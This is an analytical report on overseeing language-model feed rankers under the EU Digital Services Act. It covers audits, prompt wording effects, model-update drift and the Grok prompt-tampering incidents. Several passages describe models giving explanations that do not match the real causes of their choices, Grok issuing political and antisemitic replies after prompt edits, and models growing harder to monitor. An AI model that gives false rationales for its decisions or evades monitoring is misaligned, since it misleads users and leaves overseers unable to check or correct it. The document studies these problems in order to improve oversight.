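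A language-model labeller adds label definitions, and rules for using the labels, to a ranking system. "We consider the quality of posts" is plain language, but an author would not learn from it that X may stop counting predicted replies on a post labelled as reply bait.

A platform that uses an instruction-following ranker may have to disclose more than the prompt. In the audit of chat models, the neutral prompt was "Rank these posts", and the models still favoured news and left-leaning authors. A platform that published this prompt would disclose its entire instruction without naming any ranking criteria. Article 27 covers what determines the feed, so the better reading is that the platform must also test the model and describe the preferences that the prompt leaves out. Searches up to early December 2026 found no legal source that addresses prompts or trained networks as main parameters,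 so that reading is untested.

The option without profiling raises a similar problem. EU data protection law defines profiling roughly as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour. Platforms usually avoid it by offering a chronological feed of followed accounts. A chat model that ranked the same posts for everyone, with no information about the reader, would seem to avoid it too, although its rankings could still be politically biased. The law is less clear about feeds that users describe in words. Applying someone's written request may not count as profiling, but combining it with their viewing history almost certainly would.

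### When does a change need a new assessment?

A platform that replaces its ranker must cover the new one in its next yearly assessment at the latest, because Article 34 requires it to consider the design of its recommender. It is less clear whether the platform must assess the new ranker before launching it. If not, a platform that switched models just after finishing one assessment could run the new ranker for almost a year before having to assess it.

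A company must assess a new ranker's risks before deploying it only if the ranker is a "functionality" likely to have a critical impact. The purpose of advance assessment supports including rankers, because it is meant to catch problems before they reach people, and a new ranker can affect far more people than a new button. A company could still argue that "functionality" means features users can see, such as a chatbot.

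The proceedings against X may help to settle this. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the separate Grok investigation covers whether X assessed and reported the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, describes that report as something X will have to produce, but the Commission is investigating whether X has already breached its duty to assess and report the risks beforehand. The Commission's notice mentions this duty in connection with Grok's functions and leaves open whether the new ranker also needed an advance report.

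The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. In the audit of chat models, asking for engaging posts instead of informative ones raised the toxicity of Claude's picks from well below the pool's average to about double it. Changing the model can also matter, since the models in the YouTube study treated extreme videos differently when given the same task.

Still, a full assessment before every edit would be unworkable. Musk has said that X updates its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, which would mean at least 180 assessments a year. It would be more practical to run each new version on the same large set of posts and user histories, and compare its results on measures such as toxicity and political balance with the previous version's. Differences beyond a preset limit would trigger a full assessment. The platform should also compare each version with the last one it fully assessed,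 because many small changes could add up to a large one without any single change crossing the limit.

### What auditors would need

Isola criticizes TikTok's report for giving little information on how often people receive similar videos after watching one, whether the videos become more extreme, and whether such sequences keep people on the app longer. Auditors of any ranker could start with these questions. To answer them, they need records of what the ranker showed, to whom and in what order. What else they need to find out why it showed those items depends on its design.

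| Kind of ranker | Further records an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Engagement-trained ranker | Weights, results of live tests, and a way to run the model on chosen posts |
| Language-model labeller | Prompts, stored labels, error rates by language and dialect, and the rules that use the labels |
| Instruction-following ranker | Every version of the prompt and model, with dates, and everything the model received, including the order of the posts |
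| Feed builder | The user's description, and the sources and preferences that the model drew from it |

Platforms must keep the documents behind a risk assessment for at least three years. These documents may not be enough if a platform rents its language model from another company, because the supplier could withdraw the model and auditors could no longer test the prompt. A contract requiring the supplier to keep old versions available for audits would solve this.

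The auditors whom platforms pay under Article 37 have a right to "all relevant data and premises". Researchers have a right only to "data", and it is unclear whether that includes running the live model on matched posts, as Bekavac and Mayer propose for X. Such tests would be valuable to auditors too, and a 2023 article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, already described researchers' access as a resource that auditors can draw on.

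Regulators can learn quite a lot about a ranking system without access to the model. A Commission official told reporters that the TikTok tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", though investigators did have internal documents and data. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. This is a fair reason, but X gives the same reason for hiding its spam cutoffs, and the secrecy makes the Commission's conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

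### Influence over lawful speech

A regulator that can demand changes to a ranker can influence which lawful posts people see. In the TikTok case, investigators deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, and one official called them the "least harmful" category. No law bans "what I eat in a day" videos, yet TikTok could face a large fine over how often it recommends them. The act also lists negative effects on "civic discourse" as a risk. A regulator could use that phrase against political posts it dislikes, and a cautious company might demote them without being asked.

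Officials reply that the TikTok case is not about removing content. This is a good defence of the demand to drop viewing time, because that change would treat videos about dieting and chess alike. It is a weaker defence of the demand to spread out similar videos, because someone has to decide which subjects become harmful through repetition. The list of such subjects could start with weight loss and later include immigration. The act does require platforms to consider freedom of expression when they choose a remedy, but this does little for people who never learn that a platform has demoted their videos.

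The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, avoids some of this problem. As Martin describes it, the proposal would stop platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Legislators would debate that rule in public, and it does not single out any subject.

Instruction-following rankers would make informal pressure easier. A regulator who wants an engagement-trained ranker to show fewer posts about a subject has to persuade the company to change weights, add a filter or retrain a model. With an instruction-following ranker, the request could be a single sentence, such as "Rank divisive posts about migration lower", and the company could apply it to everyone the same day. Publishing every version of the prompt and any official request behind a change would expose this pressure. The DSA does not clearly require either, and it lets platforms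 remove information they consider confidential from their public risk and audit reports.

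## Are rankers that follow instructions easier to oversee?

A ranker that follows instructions is easier to read and quicker to correct than one trained on engagement. It is also less predictable, because slightly rewording the instruction or updating the model can noticeably change the results. The model's explanations are only a partial guide to its choices. A published formula that uses labels from a language model is probably the easiest design to oversee, since outsiders can check the labels and the arithmetic separately.

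The table compares the three designs on the four parts of oversight when the operator cooperates. X has cooperated only in part.

| Part of oversight | Engagement-trained ranker | Formula fed by a language-model labeller | Instruction-following ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what it is told | The weights are readable, but the trained model that makes the predictions is not | The label definitions and the formula are both readable | The whole instruction is in plain language, but the model's interpretation of it is not written down |
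| Testing what it does | Requires the live model and users' histories, or long observation of real feeds | People can check labels one post at a time, and anyone can recalculate the formula | Anyone with the prompt and the model can rank the same posts under different wordings |
| Learning why a post rose or fell | The formula shows which predicted action mattered, but not why the model predicted it | The stored label and the formula usually identify the cause, but not why the model chose that label | The model can give a reason, which may not be the real one |
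| Correcting it | Changing a weight is quick, but removing a learned bias takes retraining | Staff can fix a single label, a definition or a weight | Staff can change a sentence, but the change may affect any post |

The labeller is easier to oversee because each label is a claim about one post. If X labels a post as reply bait, the author can dispute it, and other people can read the post and judge who is right. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked a language model's labels in this way, using 4,503 posts from X that at least three people had labelled for the values the posts expressed. The model's labels were closer to the consensus than a typical individual's. Nobody can check in the same way whether a post deserved 12th place or 17th. Labels lose much of this advantage if the operator keeps the definitions secret, as X does with the prompts for its Grok labeller.

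### What a readable instruction allows

Suppose a platform ranks posts with the prompt "Put first whatever would help a general reader understand the day's news." Someone with no technical training can object that this leaves no room for jokes or for news from friends. X has also published what its ranker should reward, as a set of weights, but readers have to work out what a weight of 5 on replies does to a feed, which depends on predictions from a model that X keeps private.

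An instruction is also quick to change. In the YouTube study, adding a few sentences to the instructions made chat models demote extreme videos. Engineers might have to retrain an engagement-trained ranker to get the same effect.

The strongest argument for instructions is that people can test them. A company can rank the same thousand posts under two wordings and compare the results before any user sees them. Outsiders can do the same if they have the prompt, the model and a sample of posts, as in the audit that gave chat models six different prompts.

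### How much rankings change with wording

Reading the instruction is pointless if the ranker doesn't follow it. But if wording that seems unimportant changes the results, people can't tell from the instruction what the feed will contain.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to recommend products, such as software for managing customers. They compared the resulting lists with the Jaccard index:

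Jaccard index = products on both lists / products on either list

Asking the same question twice gave an index of 0.50 to 0.61. Rewording it without changing the meaning, such as replacing "best" with "top", gave 0.29. If each list had ten products, two lists would share about seven on a rerun but only four or five after a rewording. Asking the other company's model the original question gave 0.33, so rewording the question changed the list about as much as switching companies did. Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

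Those figures probably overstate the problem for feeds. The models searched the web before answering, so rewording the prompt could also change what they found. A feed ranker instead receives a fixed list of candidates. Jack and colleagues also work for a commercial vendor and present their results as a challenge to common methods of tracking brands in AI answers.

Studies without web search also find that prompt wording has large effects on some tasks. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers had language models grade the answers of competing AI systems and then ranked the systems by their grades. On the least stable task, rewording the grading prompt changed the systems' positions in 43.3 percent of comparisons, and GPT-4o finished anywhere from first to third. The graders' agreement with people hardly changed, so a company that checked only this agreement would have missed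 the changes in ranking.

*How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) reports an even wider range for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. When researchers gave it roles meant to make its rankings worse, a standard quality score (maximum 1) ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 depending on the wording. No platform would deploy such prompts, but the result suggests that an instruction's effect can't be safely guessed from its meaning.

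### Repeating the same ranking

Results can also change when nobody edits the prompt. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gave the same grade 96.3 percent of the time when it scored identical input again, though this check covered only three search queries.

Shuffling the candidates has a larger effect. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, three small open models ranked 25 films or books in many different input orders. Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings averaged 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the model and the items. The share of pairs that change order is

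(1 − tau) / 2

so between 15 and 21 percent of pairs swapped places, although neither the items nor the instruction had changed. Having the model pick one item at a time cut this to between 8 and 12 percent, but it took 25 passes instead of one.

Another remedy most often put an item the user later chose in the top five, but about 45 percent of pairs swapped places, close to the 50 percent expected from random orders. So a platform can't assume that a ranker that makes good recommendations is also stable. Two users with the same interests could get quite different feeds, and a post might rank low by chance rather than because the ranker judged it to be worse.

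Even a ranker that gives the same answer every time can contradict itself. If it compares posts in pairs, it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no order can satisfy all three preferences. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured such circles with

consistency = 1 − (circles found / most circles possible)

Five posts can form at most five circles, so one circle gives a consistency of 0.8. Pokharel and colleagues had three models prioritise people for housing support and emergency care. Llama's comparisons contained the fewest circles, but Qwen's final rankings changed the least between runs, so an auditor who used only one of these measures would have chosen Llama or Qwen as the most reliable depending on the measure. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure can detect perfectly consistent bias.

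### Same instruction, new model

Model updates are harder to notice than edits to the instruction, because the published instruction stays the same. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) measured the effect of model updates on academic peer review, where the model reads a text and grades it, much as a labeller does. Guo had twenty models review submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using the official review form.

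On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share of papers rated good enough to accept fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5.5, released in September. It fell by 53 points in a similar comparison of two Gemini models on 60 papers. Rerunning each of the four models on about 24 papers changed its verdicts on at most five.

Guo then told the models that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted, and instructed them to rate papers so that roughly the top 30 percent would pass. Opus 4.6 passed 92 percent and Opus 5.5 passed 12 percent. The models saw one paper at a time, so they could not pick the best 30 percent as a feed ranker with a full list could. But a labeller also judges each post separately, and the result shows that even a numerical instruction may not determine the outcome.

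The order of the papers changed less than the grades did. On 57 papers, the correlation between the two Opus versions' rankings was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. Rerunning the same version gave correlations of 0.87 and 0.94. If the scores behind these rankings follow a bell curve, about 23 percent of pairs would swap places after the update, compared with 11 to 16 percent on a rerun.

This matters most for labellers that use a fixed cutoff. If a new model raises every post's hostility score by the same amount, a ranker that only sorts posts will produce the same feed. But a platform that demotes any post scoring at least 4 out of 8 could demote far more posts, even though its definition of hostility hasn't changed. Platforms that label each post once and store the result would also mix old and new standards in one feed until the older posts expired.

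*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions on essay grading. Severity changed in all five, but the direction and size varied, even within a single model family, so platforms can't correct for these changes by assuming that updates always make models stricter. A standard measure of scoring agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

A platform can delay the problem by pinning, which means staying on one version of a model. Pinning doesn't remove the variation between runs, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports for two versions of Claude Sonnet. Pinning also depends on the supplier. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists what can change in a hosted model while a customer's prompt stays the same, including its parameters, its default instructions, how it splits text into tokens and the software that runs it.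 A platform could avoid most of these changes by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though it might have to accept a weaker model.

### Do a model's reasons match its choices?

A ranker that follows instructions can generate an explanation when a user asks why a post ranked low. This helps oversight only if the explanation reflects what caused the low ranking.

The best evidence in favour of such explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and asked for an explanation along with each answer. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure was

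gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised the predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it would gain 9 of the 30 percentage points available, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. By this measure, the actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, so they contain some information about how the model decides.

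But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It did nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A feed ranker could similarly explain that it had demoted a post for its insults, but not demote posts with the same insults against the other party.

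In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models a simple ranking task in which they chose between two summaries of a document and explained why. In most of the tests, the summaries were paraphrases of each other, and the researchers changed only the labels attributing each one to a language model or an older system. When the researchers showed the models false labels and then the true ones, the models reversed or revised their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases. Some models also kept the same verdict but changed their reasons to fit a false label.

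When the models had to record evidence from the texts before choosing, these revisions fell to between 5 and 22 percent. The models also declared more ties, which is the right answer for two equivalent summaries but wouldn't help a platform that has to put one post above the other. Merely asking the models to consider criteria such as accuracy and completeness before deciding hardly reduced the revisions.

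*FIRE* (2025) reports that the explanations generated by recommendation systems often fail to reflect the reasoning behind a recommendation, and gives examples from several systems, including "this is a great movie". This is partly because researchers have often judged explanations by how closely they resemble users' reviews. A review describes how someone felt about a film, which may have nothing to do with why a system recommended it.

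Better models may help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models explain their decisions more faithfully, but that some prompts make explanations more humanlike and less faithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make people too confident in a model's decisions. A platform could easily make this worse by choosing the explanations that users find most satisfying.

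Changing a post and ranking it again is a more reliable way to find out why it ranked low. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of experiment for chat models. In one case, Google's Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled it. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another model predict which edits would matter.

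To investigate a disputed post, a platform could remove an insult, swap the party names or shorten the text, then run the ranker on each version many times to allow for chance. Each investigation using Karvonen and colleagues' method costs about one or two dollars with a leading model, which is affordable for appeals but not for every post. The method also won't always find a reason. Their evaluation excluded cases in which trivial changes shifted the output for no apparent reason, and choices between two similar posts may often be such cases.

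Frontier models in general are becoming harder to monitor, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### Who can change the instruction?

A one-sentence instruction that changes everyone's feed can distort it as well as improve it. The best-known examples involve Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies publicly to users on X.

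At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt. Grok then began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa (The Decoder, 2025). In a statement reproduced by the South African news site IT-Online, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process, and Neowin (2025) noted that xAI did not name them. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

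xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, some of which praised Hitler, and xAI reversed changes to its prompt. In an apology on 12 July, the company blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said it found the harmful lines by testing the instructions piece by piece, a kind of experiment that written instructions make possible.

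Both incidents concerned a chatbot, not the For You feed, whose published ranker does not process the text of posts. But they show that a few lines can change a system's political output for everyone within hours, whether deliberately or by accident. They also show that a review process offers little protection if an employee can bypass it.

People would find it much harder to notice a similar change in a feed. Grok's replies were public, so anyone could see that they mentioned South Africa when nobody had asked about it. If someone added the line "Rank posts about South Africa lower" to a ranking prompt, each user would see a slightly different feed without knowing which posts were missing.

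Owners can also interfere with engagement-trained rankers, for example by boosting their own posts. But a prompt gives them much finer control, because it can single out an argument, a tone or a politician's nickname.

Control could also become concentrated among the companies that supply the models. If several platforms rented the same model, one update could change all their feeds on the same day. Using different suppliers might not solve this. Pagan and colleagues found broadly similar preferences in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suspect overlapping training data is the cause. Changing the prompt altered the political mix of selected authors much less than it altered features such as word length.

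The product lists from Jack and colleagues suggest that models from different companies can still differ a lot on individual items. An author whose post one model ranks low may therefore do well on a platform that uses another model. But people whose topics or style most models rank lower, such as those who write about daily life instead of the news, could lose readers everywhere.

### Checks that might work

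xAI's experience gives mixed evidence on publishing prompts. Publication lets outsiders read and criticise each change, but it did not prevent the July incident. A public file of intended instructions may also leave out old ones that return by accident. A public change log should therefore record the full instructions that the model receives and who approved each change. The ranking software could also refuse to run any prompt that is not in the public log, which would make a quiet edit at three in the morning much harder. Outsiders would still need an independent check that the live system uses this software.

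A standing test that ranks the same posts after every update could catch changes in the model and show when EU law calls for a new risk assessment. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends continual retesting because suppliers can update or retire models without notice. Guo argues that anyone who uses a cutoff should check it against human decisions for each model version. Guo's results are good evidence that such tests can detect a change, since the shift between versions was far larger than the variation between runs.

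The platform first has to measure that variation. If reruns of the current ranker swap 13 percent of pairs and the new model swaps 23 percent, the feed has changed by more than chance would explain. A test of only the feed's average quality could miss such a change.

Tests that reuse the same items also become less reliable as models learn about those items. Guo found that Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it said it recognised, when about five acceptances were expected. A famous old post could similarly rank high because the model has learned that it did well. Platforms should combine a fixed set of posts with fresh ones, and let outsiders choose some of the posts so that the company can't tune its ranker to the test.

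Outside audits have a good record of finding problems, such as the rightward tilt in X's feed and the gaps in X's published code. There is much less evidence that audits lead companies to change their rankers. The European Commission's tests of TikTok's feed have led to demands for specific changes, but the findings are preliminary and TikTok disputes them. An audit of an instruction-following ranker could be cheaper than these audits if the platform let auditors rerun its rankings.

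Users could also hold rankers to account by leaving the ones they distrust. There is little evidence for this, because most people keep the default, as they did on X before the 2023 experiment. But even a few people who switch can reveal differences that users of a single feed would never see.

Ten feeds with different prompts may offer less choice than they seem to if they all use the same language model. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) cautions that combining related models may not cancel out their biases, because they share training data, and the same would apply to these feeds. A platform that offers a choice of feeds should therefore include at least one that is ranked without a language model, such as a chronological feed. Auditors could also use it as a baseline for comparing the others.
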